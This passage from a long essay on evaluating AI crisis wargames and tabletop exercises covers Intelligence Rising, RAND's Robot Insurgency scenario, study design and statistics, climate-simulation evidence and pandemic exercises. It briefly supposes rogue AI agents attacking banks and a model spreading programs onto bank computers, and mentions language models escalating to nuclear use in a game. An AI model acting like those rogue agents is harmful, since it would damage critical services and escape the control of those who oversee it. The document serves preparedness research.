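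Experts working without a method are a weak baseline, however. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports that their forecasts were little better than guesses. A fairer comparison is with structured analogies, in which experts list similar past conflicts and base their forecast on how those ended. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, this method was right 45 percent of the time, so role-play's advantage over it is roughly half its advantage over experts without a method. Structured analogies are also much cheaper than role-play, although experts would struggle to find good analogies for a rogue AI agent.

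Other researchers disputed the comparison with game theory. According to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), one of them, Bolton, argued that people need some game theory to design a role-play. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that the critics' concerns did not undermine his conclusion. He later acknowledged that he had no evidence the game theorists had built formal models, so he may have tested their hunches instead of game theory. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, thought the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists, but he was hardly neutral, since he had supplied four of Green's first six conflicts.

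The list of answers is a bigger problem for AI exercises, because nobody can give a cabinet a short list that is sure to contain the right outcome of an AI crisis. Green's role-players knew they would have to match their decision to one of a few options, and he had compiled most of the lists after the conflicts ended. Even so, for three of the eight conflicts, most of his raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. Green also warns that eight conflicts is a small sample.

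Green's experiments offer some reassurance to organisers who cannot get ministers to take part. Most of his players were students who did not resemble the people they played. In an investment dispute, groups in which he gave the leading roles to "natural leaders" and the technical ones to students good with numbers were right in 5 of 8 cases, compared with 5 of 9 for the other groups. But playing a finance minister is harder than playing a nurse who wants higher pay, because a junior analyst in the role also has to know what the minister can order and whom the minister fears.

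A good prediction is useful only if it persuades somebody. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once role-played how rival generators would behave in a new market. The result contradicted their beliefs, so they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is one account given in hindsight, and companies rarely tell researchers about role-plays they were right to ignore.

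### Three facilitators and 43 games

The facilitators' study of Intelligence Rising is unusually open about its weaknesses, so it is a good source on what can distort a record.

After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form describing each stage and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and international agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had 17 forms for 43 games. Facilitators had also written reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For games with neither a form nor a report, the study relies on memories up to four years old.

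Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. Each facilitator worked alone to list answers to the research questions, and then the three sorted the answers into groups together. Working separately at first was sensible, but the facilitators had been swapping lessons for years, so their answers were not independent. The study's summary describes Saeri as an independent party, but he is one of the four authors.

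The other three authors designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results. Facilitators decided many of the results by judgement, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. A game could therefore end in catastrophe under one facilitator and not under another. The three ran 20, 19 and 15 games, some of them jointly, so comparing how each person's games ended would be an easy test of this.

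After four years, the facilitators had become much more worried that an AI race could start a war. Running a game can usefully reveal consequences of its designers' assumptions that they had missed, but it cannot show whether those assumptions are true.

The missing forms also weaken the finding that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. If the 43 games were independent and the memories of them are accurate, the true rate of delay in such games could still be as high as 7 percent. If only the 17 games with forms are counted, it could be as high as 16 percent.

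#### Who came and whom they played

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Nearly all the others were for groups that had arranged to play, mostly through word of mouth. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. The study's list of client groups includes companies, think tanks and university courses, but has no category for governments.

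RAND recruited more widely, but it still started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy and later added others who had shown an interest in the subject. Somebody who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to give up an afternoon for an exercise about its risks. When participants agree that the danger is serious, many of them probably thought so before they arrived. An organiser could instead ask each agency to send whoever would be on duty that day.

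Players may also misjudge how the people they represent would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Players came mostly from Europe and North America and were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, but their confidence did not necessarily make them accurate. Teams playing the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, which shows only how these players imagine that government.

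The low stakes of an exercise affect everyone taking part, including real ministers. No participant will face an inquiry for cutting off the hospitals, as a minister might in a real crisis. That could make players bolder than they would be in office, or quicker to choose whatever looks responsible in front of colleagues. Organisers could raise the stakes a little by having each group defend its decision that afternoon to people playing a parliamentary committee.

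#### Changes between runs

RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its suggested courses of action to sharpen the discussion. This is good practice when exploring a problem, because the first version of a scenario is seldom the best, but it makes groups harder to compare. If the organisers add an option because the first group liked it, later groups may discuss it only because it is listed. Smith and colleagues do not list the changes. Organisers can keep a dated copy of each version and stop making changes once they start counting results across groups.

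### Giving groups different versions

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, by Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, observes that traditional wargames have often been one-off, exploratory events that may not collect data rigorously. Experimental wargaming is designed like a medical trial. Organisers prepare two versions of a game that differ in one respect, assign groups to them at random and compare what the groups do. Random assignment prevents the organisers from steering stronger groups to the harder version, even unintentionally.

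SIGNAL is an online game in which three players run invented countries for five rounds. Fixed rules decide every result, so no facilitator can influence it. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to study whether smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. The two nuclear powers had only large weapons in 209 games, and also had the specialised ones in another 216. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed people about similar situations. The extra weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. A researcher who had run only the survey would have been more confident about the danger. The players included people recruited through a university laboratory and an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how a president would behave.

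In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players in 115 teams faced the same confrontation between two nuclear states. The versions differed only in whether a team had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had such a weakness. The greater danger turned out to be overconfidence among teams that could hack the enemy. Many scholars had expected it to be fear, with a state striking first because its own system was vulnerable. An analyst who had watched only two or three sessions might easily have seen the fear and missed the difference between the versions.

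Small details of a briefing can affect the outcome of an exercise as much as the factor being studied. War on the Rocks describes a nuclear crisis game played by language models, in which giving one side new tactical weapons did not lead to escalation, but instructing that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. People may react differently, but organizers can easily repeat the test with human players by adding a sentence to a role card.

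For the bank attack, organisers could test whether a clear legal power speeds up decisions. Half the groups would get a lawyer's card naming a minister who can order a shutdown, and the other half would get a card stating that the law is unclear. Suppose 50 percent of groups with the clear card order a shutdown in time, and 20 percent of the other groups do. The organisers would need roughly 40 groups for each version, or 960 people in groups of twelve, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. RAND's 52 runs up to October 2025 would have been too few. With only four groups per version, three shutdowns against one would be weak evidence, because a split at least that favourable to the clear card would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the card made no difference.

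No government will lend 960 senior officials to such a study. Organisers could run the large comparison with junior staff and then hold a few sessions to see whether ministers behave similarly. Even a clear result would show only that the card changes what groups decide, and engineers would still have to work out whether an earlier shutdown saves the banks.

### The charge of advocacy

The stated purposes of Intelligence Rising are to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Its early funding came from the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work from its own income and from gifts. The donors include Open Philanthropy, Longview and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have also funded efforts to reduce AI risk.

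A critic could call the result circular, because donors who worry about AI pay for a frightening scenario, officials already interested in AI attend, and the report states that officials want better preparation. The best evidence for this charge comes from the designers of Intelligence Rising, who made AI progress in the game faster than their own central estimates, partly so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had expected.

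Avin and colleagues say they point out the game's fast timeline in every debrief. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that this timeline kept world politics familiar enough to play, and that real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their original estimates. Their report supports the timeline more than it supports the exercise as a method. Players in 2020 changed their minds because of a rule in a game, and a rule that exaggerated the danger could have changed their minds just as much.

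The charge of sponsor bias matters most when an exercise seems to show that a danger is likely or deserves more money than other dangers. It matters much less when an exercise exposes a gap, such as a telephone number in a playbook that does not work, because the gap exists regardless of who paid for the session. Other sponsors would not be neutral either. A company that hosts an exercise about its own model has reasons to prefer a scenario in which the model is easy to control.

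The most common response to concerns about donor influence is to disclose the funding. RAND names its donors, says that they have no influence over its findings, and had two colleagues review the report. Readers then know where to be sceptical, but not how sceptical to be. Donors can also shape a body of research without editing any of it, because their money helps determine which scenarios anyone runs.

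Independent analysts would help more. The organisers could give recordings of the sessions to a team that did not design the exercise and has a different funder. Before the first run, both teams would write down what result would count as finding no gap. Saeri's role in the Intelligence Rising study was a step in this direction.

The most convincing reply would be to run some scenarios in which the alarm is false. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, the second turn confirms that rogue AI agents are behind the attack, so participants who feared this never had to ask whether they were overreacting. A designer could prepare two versions of the bank attack that open with the same reports. Criminals would be responsible in the first, while in the second a call to the bank would reveal that it had hired the supposed attackers to test its security. A group that ordered a shutdown without calling the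 bank would be lucky that the attack was real in the first version, and would cut off the hospitals needlessly in the second.

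## Measuring learning and shared understanding

Participants may learn something from a session on the bank attack even if it produces no reliable finding about policy, and organisers can test that separately. Asking participants whether they learned is a poor test. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes an exercise for 18 doctors in specialist training. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and everyone who answered the final survey called the exercise an effective way to learn, but their scores on a test of medical knowledge rose only from 63 to 64 percent.

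Only 13 people answered the final survey, so the test could have missed a modest gain in knowledge. The rise in confidence would still be a concern, because officials who feel much more confident about AI without knowing more about it may be slower to consult an engineer.

### Four levels of evidence

Training evaluators often use Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scheme. Reaction is what participants thought of the training, learning is what they gained from it, behaviour is what they do differently at work, and results are the wider effects. The table applies the scheme to the bank exercise and divides learning into knowledge and beliefs.

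| Level | Easy question | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | How would you rate the session? | Does the participant send a colleague to the next one? |
| Learning: knowledge | Do you understand open-weight models better now? | Can the participant say who could switch one off after its release? |
| Learning: beliefs | Are you more worried about AI? | What probability does the participant give to such an attack, before and after? |
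| Behaviour | Do you plan to work differently? | Four months later, does the official know which engineer to ring? |
| Results | How many AI meetings has the ministry held since? | How long does a warning take to reach every bank in the next drill? |

Evaluators can end up relying on easy questions at every level. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report success at all four levels in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise*. Ninety nurses from 30 healthcare institutions in the Chinese province of Anhui competed in teams for four and a half hours, dealing with an earthquake, a road accident and an unknown respiratory disease. The nurses' knowledge scores rose, but these were self-ratings on a scale from "absent" to "excellent". Hu and colleagues measured behaviour by the nurses' opinions of the teaching, which they acknowledge is only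 a proxy. They measured results by counting the institutions' disaster-related activities in 2025, including more than 220 public education events. An ethics committee approved the study on 31 July 2025, so some of those events probably took place before the exercise.

Changes in belief need the most careful interpretation. When an exercise raises an official's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 to 40 percent, the official has learned something only if the new estimate is better.

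### Three measures of shared understanding

To measure whether officials and engineers understand each other, organisers have to ask both groups the same questions and have each group guess the other's answers. Testing each person's knowledge does not show this. Organisers can then calculate the gap between the two groups' answers, the accuracy of each group's answers, and how well each group predicts the other's.

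Suppose officials and engineers are asked how many hours the AI company would need to block certain kinds of request. The officials' average answer is one hour and the engineers' is six. When the company tries it in a drill, it takes five. The two groups' answers are five hours apart, with the officials wrong by four hours and the engineers by one. The officials also guessed that the engineers would say two hours, which is wrong by four. If the engineers had correctly guessed that officials expect a block within the hour, they would know to correct that belief before anyone made a plan that depended on it.

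The gap between the officials' and the engineers' estimates can close without either group understanding the risks better. Closing it is nevertheless the most tempting goal, because it is easy to calculate and sounds like success. The gap closes if both groups come to believe, wrongly, that switching off the model removes the programs it has already installed on the banks' computers. It also closes if the officials copy the engineers' numbers, in which case they will not know how to revise them when the facts change.

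A good session can even widen the gap between the groups' estimates. Suppose officials and engineers both begin by putting the chance of a "loss of control" within five years at 30 percent. During the debrief, they discover that the officials meant a company losing track of its model for a day, while the engineers meant a model that nobody can ever stop. Once everybody uses the engineers' definition, the officials say 2 percent and the engineers still say 30. The gap has grown from zero to 28 percentage points, although the two groups now understand each other better.

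Some disagreements should remain after the session. An official and an engineer may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to cut off the hospitals to save the banks. In that case, the useful measure is whether each can state the other's reasons.

Accuracy is harder to score because someone has to know the right answer. A drill can show how long a block takes, and a government lawyer can say whether a minister may order a shutdown. Engineers and officials should both answer the legal questions, since engineers also have things to learn. On the day of the exercise, nobody can mark an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented attack, so organisers should report such estimates separately from the knowledge test.

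### A worked example

Suppose organisers ask participants, before and after the exercise, for the probability that criminals will use an AI model to stop payments at a large bank within two years. On the same dates, they ask the same question of a comparison group of similar officials and experts who do not take part.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in the exercise | 20% | 40% |
| Experts in the exercise | 60% | 50% |
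| Gap in the exercise group | 40 points | 10 points |
| Gap in the comparison group | 40 points | 35 points |

The gap shrank by 30 points among participants and by 5 points in the comparison group. The estimated effect of the exercise is the difference between these changes:

(40 − 10) − (40 − 35) = 25 points

Without the comparison group, the organisers would have credited the exercise with all 30 points. Five of those points could have come from a news story everyone read, or from answering the same question twice. Outside events matter a great deal in this field. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, timed so that researchers could look for changes after the release of ChatGPT. If an exercise had taken place between those surveys, its organisers could easily have credited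 it with a change that ChatGPT caused.

The 25 points do not show which group was right. If the best possible estimate was 45 percent, the exercise would have made both groups more accurate, since each finished within 5 points of it. But if it was 10 percent, the officials' error would have grown from 10 points to 30, while the experts' shrank from 50 to 40. The average error would have risen from 30 points to 35, even though the gap between the groups had shrunk by three-quarters.

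Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. An average of 40 percent might mean that every official said 40, or that half said 10 and half said 70. The second group would struggle to agree in a crisis, so organisers should publish the spread of answers too.

### How many people it takes

A change in a small group may be due to chance. Researchers usually plan a study so that it has 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. That means a real effect of the planned size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five, while an exercise with no effect would do so only one time in twenty. For one group surveyed before and after, the smallest change that meets this standard is

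d = (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √n = 2.8 ÷ √n

where n is the number of people. The result, d, is in standard deviations, which here describe how much people differ in how far their answers move. RAND's two-hour crisis meetings have at most 16 participants, and 2.8 ÷ √16 is 0.7. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a single session can reliably reveal only an average shift of about 14 points. Many useful exercises would fail that test.

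Ten sessions of 12 people give 120 participants, and the smallest detectable change falls to about 0.26, or 5 points. But this assumes that the participants are independent, and people in the same session hear the same facilitator and persuade one another. To allow for this, researchers multiply by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of people per session and ρ (rho) is the correlation between people in the same session. With 12 people and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is √2.1, or about 1.45, which raises the smallest detectable change to 0.37, or about 7 points. Extra sessions therefore help more than extra chairs. With 240 people, twenty sessions of 12 could reveal a change of 0.26, but ten sessions of 24 only 0.33.

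A comparison group adds uncertainty. If ten groups of 12 take part in the exercise and ten similar groups do not, the smallest detectable difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.52. All these figures are slightly optimistic when there are only a few sessions.

By the same arithmetic, the 25-point estimate would be weak evidence if it came from one session. Suppose the session and the comparison group each had six officials and six experts, and individual changes again had a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimate depends on four averages of six people each, so its standard error is 20 × √(4 ÷ 6), or about 16 points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −7 to 57, which includes zero. The organisers would need at least four sessions and four comparison groups to detect an effect of 25 points reliably.

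Hu and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 68 nurses for a 90 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.4 standard deviations, and they recruited 90. However, they treated the nurses as independent when the nurses had competed in teams.

### What AI exercises have measured

No AI exercise described so far has published a controlled measurement of what participants learned. Intelligence Rising has come closest to collecting the data. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where the game began, lists three evaluation methods: participant surveys before and after the game, observation during play, and facilitator assessments. The page promised publications "shortly".

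The study of 43 games by Gruetzemacher and colleagues includes the facilitators' assessments but not the players' survey answers. It refers to forthcoming work by Mani and colleagues on how the game affects players, and the version published in February 2025 still called the player evaluations forthcoming. As of early December 2026, they do not seem to have appeared. Academic papers are often late, so the delay is not a sign that the game failed to teach anything, but the surveys should not count as evidence until others can read them.

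When the results appear, readers will need to know which questions the players answered. CSER wants the game to make the risks of AI "feel more plausible". A survey could show that it does this without showing that players became better informed. Testing what they learned would require questions with known answers, such as what an export ban covers.

Newer games have the same problem. In December 2024 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour game about AI and ethics for thirty students and staff. Its blog post *Age of Intelligence* reports that the role-playing helped participants understand opposing views, but the team had not yet done its planned player interviews or data analysis.

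### Evidence from climate simulations

Climate researchers have done far more testing. In World Climate, players represent countries or blocs at UN negotiations and pledge cuts in emissions. A computer model called C-ROADS then calculates how much the planet would warm. In the organisers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short, which leads players to ask why.

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed players in 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. The sessions lasted 1.5 to 3 hours. The effect sizes in the table are the average change divided by the spread of people's answers. Researchers usually call 0.3 small and 0.5 medium.

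| | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that people are the main cause of climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the air | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency, from 0 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act, from 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The second row is the most impressive because even well-educated adults get this question wrong. Carbon dioxide in the air keeps building up for as long as emissions exceed what plants and oceans absorb, but many people think it will stop rising once emissions stop rising. Half the players still got this wrong afterwards, so the facilitator of an AI exercise should not assume that everybody has understood the main technical point just because the discussion went well.

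The study by Rooney-Varga and colleagues has no comparison group, and only 42 percent of participants provided usable surveys both before and after their session. The researchers checked whether self-selection by volunteers had inflated the results, and found similar gains among people who had to attend as part of an unrelated course. Their statistical tests treat participants as independent. A correlation of 0.1 between participants in the same session would roughly double the margins of error, but the main gains would still exceed them.

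Players who started with low scores gained the most, while those in the top third slipped slightly. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling effect, since people who are already very concerned have little room to become more so. Part of the difference is probably regression to the mean. People who score unusually low one day tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. An organiser who reports that an AI exercise worked best for the least informed officials should check for the same pattern in a comparison group.

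Players whose sense of urgency grew were more likely to say they would act, but those whose knowledge grew were not. An exercise could therefore motivate officials to act without improving their judgement about what to do.

#### A trial with random assignment

The strongest evidence comes from France. *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions* (Bradley, Chazottes et al., 2026) tested a three-hour workshop in which students choose ways to cut emissions over eight rounds and see the effect of each choice. The trial covered 167 workshops and 1,845 students at ten universities. Attendance was compulsory, so the researchers could not have a control group that skipped the workshop. Instead, they randomly chose which workshops to survey just before the session and which just after.

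Support for each of three costly policies was about 7 percentage points higher among students surveyed after the workshop than among those surveyed before it. For example, support for a tax that doubles the price of beef rose from 34 percent to almost 41 percent. The increases came mainly from a stronger belief that the policies would work. Students also knew more about where emissions come from. However, when students could give part of a possible €100 lottery prize to a climate charity, those surveyed after the workshop gave €2.55 less on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

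Six weeks later, only 330 students, or 18 percent, answered a second survey. Among them, the workshop seemed to have raised support for the beef tax by 20 to 22 points, about three times the effect on the day. The larger effect is more likely to reflect who replied than a real increase, since those students were more left-wing and ate less red meat than the rest. Bradley and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. They also warn that students who had just finished the workshop may have given the answers they thought were expected.

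#### Simulations for leaders

Students are an imperfect substitute for ministers, but one study recruited people with power. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) reports on 949 participants in 37 sessions with En-ROADS, a newer climate model. Climate Interactive, which helps develop the model, says in *New Research* (2026) that the participants included members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives.

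Participants became better at identifying which policies do most to limit warming, such as carbon pricing and cutting methane, and at recognising popular measures that do little, such as planting trees. Testing both was useful because a session that only made people enthusiastic would have raised their opinion of every measure.

The researchers could match only about 290 participants, or 31 percent, across the two surveys. They also interviewed 42 people, most of whom said they had taken or planned some action, such as introducing a carbon price within their company. People who attend a climate workshop may have been planning such actions anyway.

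The evidence on lasting effects has the same weakness. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) summarises research on more than 1,200 players of a related role-play, many of whom took action they attributed to the game, with effects lasting months. In an earlier follow-up to World Climate, described by the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative, researchers invited the 39 students whose sense of urgency had grown most and interviewed 12 of them two weeks to nine months later. Researchers can use those interviews to learn how a lasting effect comes about, but not to estimate how common it is.

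A more demanding test would observe what leaders do rather than ask them about it. *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?* describes a project with more than 1,500 leaders that combines surveys and interviews with an analysis of what they say and do in public before and after the simulation. Analyzing public behavior would work better for a member of Congress who gives speeches and sponsors bills than for a civil servant whose most important work is confidential.

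### Evidence from emergency training

Health workers have tested tabletop exercises more often than AI researchers have, and their exercises deal more directly with crises. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a review of training studies, cites a study by Mirzaei and colleagues in which lectures improved preparedness and lectures combined with tabletop exercises improved it more. Comparing exercises with lectures is more useful than comparing them with no training, because a ministry that rejects an exercise will probably hold a briefing instead. The review also describes lasting gains from a programme that combined workshops, tabletop exercises and practical manoeuvres, though this result doesn't show how much the tabletop exercises contributed.

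Other studies have found improvements but had no control group. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* reports that nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals knew more after an exercise than before it. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* describes training for 26 emergency health professionals, 26 hospital administrators and 26 community workers in India. Participants moved miniature figures around a model disaster. All three groups improved, with large effects, but the training also included lectures, which may account for much of the gain. Because the three groups answered the same kind of questionnaire, the researchers could also have measured whether the groups' answers became more similar, which organisers of an AI exercise would want to know.

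A test can also be too easy to show what people learned. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of exercises and training, describes a programme for health departments in which 90 percent of those tested got every question right. The evaluation also found that the tabletop exercise helped people learn the language of preparedness and exposed major gaps, but that two hours, the length of RAND's crisis meetings, was too short for it to be really effective.

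Cybersecurity exercises would be the closest match to the bank attack, but the evidence on them can be extremely thin. *AgentBnB* (2025) tested a software version of a cybersecurity card game, with help from a language model, on four student volunteers. Each played alone for about an hour and then reported what they had learned. By the formula above, a trial with four people could detect only a change of at least 1.4 standard deviations, which almost no training achieves. The trial was a reasonable test of whether the software works, but it provides very little evidence about whether players learn.

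### What carries over to senior officials

Based on these studies, a well-run exercise of two or three hours can probably teach specific facts and shift opinions modestly, at least for a while. Officials probably respond much as other people do. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US government policymakers and members of the public to value public programmes. When a programme achieved 10 percent more, policymakers valued it only about 3 percent more, and the public about 2 percent more. Presenting programmes side by side, or combining their effects into one number, raised both figures by about 2 percentage points.

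That experiment involved decisions made on paper in calm conditions. In a crisis meeting, a deputy minister also has to consider the minister, the rival department and the next day's press coverage, and no study of students can show how much of a lesson officials would still apply under those pressures. Senior officials also change jobs, and their knowledge of whom to call leaves with them unless it is written in a playbook.

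The size of the gains may not carry over either. Specialists who already know the answers have little room to improve, while a finance official who has never heard of an open-weight model could learn a lot in an hour. A single average for a mixed group would hide this difference.

The biggest difference between climate and AI exercises is that nobody has a model of an AI race or a rogue agent comparable to C-ROADS, which closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850. A player who learns to predict what C-ROADS will do has learned something about the climate. An AI exercise could teach its players just as effectively, but what they learn could be the designer's guesses. The climate results apply best to the parts of an AI exercise with checkable answers, such as what a shutdown can reach, who has the power to order it and how long a warning takes. They give little reason to trust a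 change in officials' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

### An evaluation for a two-hour session

Suppose a finance ministry can arrange eight groups, each with six officials and six engineers or other technical experts. It picks four groups at random to play in March, and the other four play in July. Everyone gets to take part, which makes it easier to win support for the plan. The July groups serve as the comparison until they play.

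| When | Groups playing in March | Groups playing in July |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Answer a ten-minute questionnaire. | Answer the same questionnaire. |
| Mid-March | Play for two hours, hold the debrief, then answer again. | Attend a two-hour briefing by the same experts, then answer again. |
| Early July | Answer a third time and solve a short new problem. | Do the same, before playing. |

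This design tests whether the exercise teaches more than a briefing does. If the ministry only wants to know whether the exercise teaches anything, the second set of groups can skip the briefing. The difference between the two sets should then be larger and easier to detect.

Ten questions are enough. These can include four on technical facts, four on law and organisation, and two that require probability estimates. For four of the ten, participants also guess the other profession's average answer. A lawyer and an engineer who will not attend should write down the correct answers to the factual questions before the first session, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

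One factual question should test for a mistake the story might encourage, such as believing that the model could reach a computer with no network connection. One of the two probabilities participants estimate should concern a danger the session never mentions, such as a major chemical accident. If estimates of that danger rise as well, the session has probably made people more anxious in general.

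The facilitator should not see the questions, or the debrief may end up preparing participants for the test. An observer can record what people do during play, such as how many minutes pass before an official asks whether the company can block only some requests. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* describes an evaluation of disaster training that combined tests before and after the training with an observer's checklist and interviews. The checklist is valuable because it doesn't depend on what participants remember or are willing to admit.

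In July, participants read three paragraphs about a different incident, such as a company's AI agent sending false payment instructions, and say whom they would call first and what they would ask. They also name one thing they have done since March because of something they learned about AI, and the organisers ask for evidence, such as a diary date or a changed line in a contact list. The comparison groups answer the question about actions too, because some of their members will also have acted on something they learned about AI.

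Any follow-up is liable to get too few replies, as happened in the French trial. The organisers can book everyone's July appointment in March, keep it to fifteen minutes and do it by telephone. They should also ring people who have changed jobs. Each participant needs a private code that links their three questionnaires. Somebody outside the ministry should hold the list of names, because senior officials will not risk giving wrong answers that colleagues might see.

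Eight groups are enough to detect a large change of about 25 points in the gap between professions, but not a small one. Before March, the organisers should choose one main measure, such as the share of factual questions that people answer correctly in July, and they should publish the result whatever it is. Ministries that use the same ten questions could later combine their data.

A ministry that can run only one session should use the questionnaire to find out what participants have misunderstood, not to seek statistically significant results. If five of the six officials still believe after the debrief that the company can switch off an open-weight model, the organisers can send everyone a correction the next morning.

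## Whether exercises change policy and preparation

A correction sent the next morning can fix a mistaken belief, but most faults that an exercise exposes remain until somebody changes a contract, a budget or a law. The organisers have to identify each fault, and somebody has to take responsibility for fixing it, with money and a deadline. A later exercise then has to test whether the change works.

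### From a fault to a repair

The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), FEMA's standard method for emergency exercises, uses an improvement plan for most of these steps. After an exercise, the organisers draft an after-action report and meet the participating organisations to agree on corrective actions. The plan lists each action with the fault it is meant to correct, the responsible organisation, a named contact, and start and completion dates. Officials track the actions until they are complete and use the results to plan the next exercises.

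A plan for the bank attack might include these entries. The last column is an addition to the standard form.

| Fault | Corrective action | Responsible | Deadline | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether a minister can order a shutdown. | Write a legal opinion and, if there is no such power, draft a law. | The finance ministry's chief lawyer | Six weeks for the opinion | Ask a new duty officer at night who can sign the order. |
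| The AI company cannot reach the banks at night. | Exchange numbers and check them monthly. | The cybersecurity agency's duty manager | Two weeks | Ring one of the numbers without warning. |
| The government cannot test the model itself. | Hire evaluators or sign a contract with some. | The head of the cybersecurity agency | Next year's budget | Give the evaluators an unfamiliar model and two days. |

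The standard form has no column for funding, which the third repair needs before it can start. As a result, a fault that is cheap to fix can be closed within weeks, while an expensive one listed beside it is postponed from one year's plan to the next.

Many plans to fix weaknesses found in an exercise fail because nobody is responsible for carrying them out. A recommendation such as "the government should improve coordination" gives no official a specific task. A named official may change jobs, so it is safer to assign each action to a post and include it in the handover notes. Secrecy can also prevent repairs, because a bank cannot fix a weakness if a ministry withholds the report describing it. The organisers can usually publish the list of actions and keep back the technical details.

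Fixes made after an exercise can also go out of date. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* warns that staff forget their training and that rapid advances in AI can make response procedures obsolete. For example, a plan that relies on a company shutting down its model may become useless within months if an equally capable open-weight model appears.

### Exercise Cygnus

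Pandemic planning is a demanding test of whether governments act on exercises, because a real pandemic followed. In October 2016 more than 950 people from central and local government, the health service and other bodies spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic in Britain. Public Health England concluded in its July 2017 report that the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The report listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need to work out how many extra patients the social care system could take.

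The government acted on some of this. In 2017 it set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which oversaw work on health and social care and on a draft emergency law. That draft became the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Writing such a law from scratch would have taken much longer.

Much of the other work stalled when officials had to prepare for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in 2021 that these preparations had at one stage occupied 56 of the 94 full-time staff in the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team. In June 2020, the government counted only 8 of the 22 lessons as fully dealt with. The public could not press for the rest because the government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it.

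The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza and neglected preparations for large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation. The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that governments publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months, and an action plan saying who would do what within six months, unless national security prevented it. The government held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

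### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a pandemic exercise, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part in the main exercise in August. The department's draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, a lack of money for the response, and too little domestic capacity to make masks and other medical supplies.

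The *New York Times* published the draft in March 2020. The White House told the newspaper that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on influenza vaccines, which the president signed in September 2019. The order dealt with how quickly and how well the country could make those vaccines. It did not address masks or settle who would lead the response.

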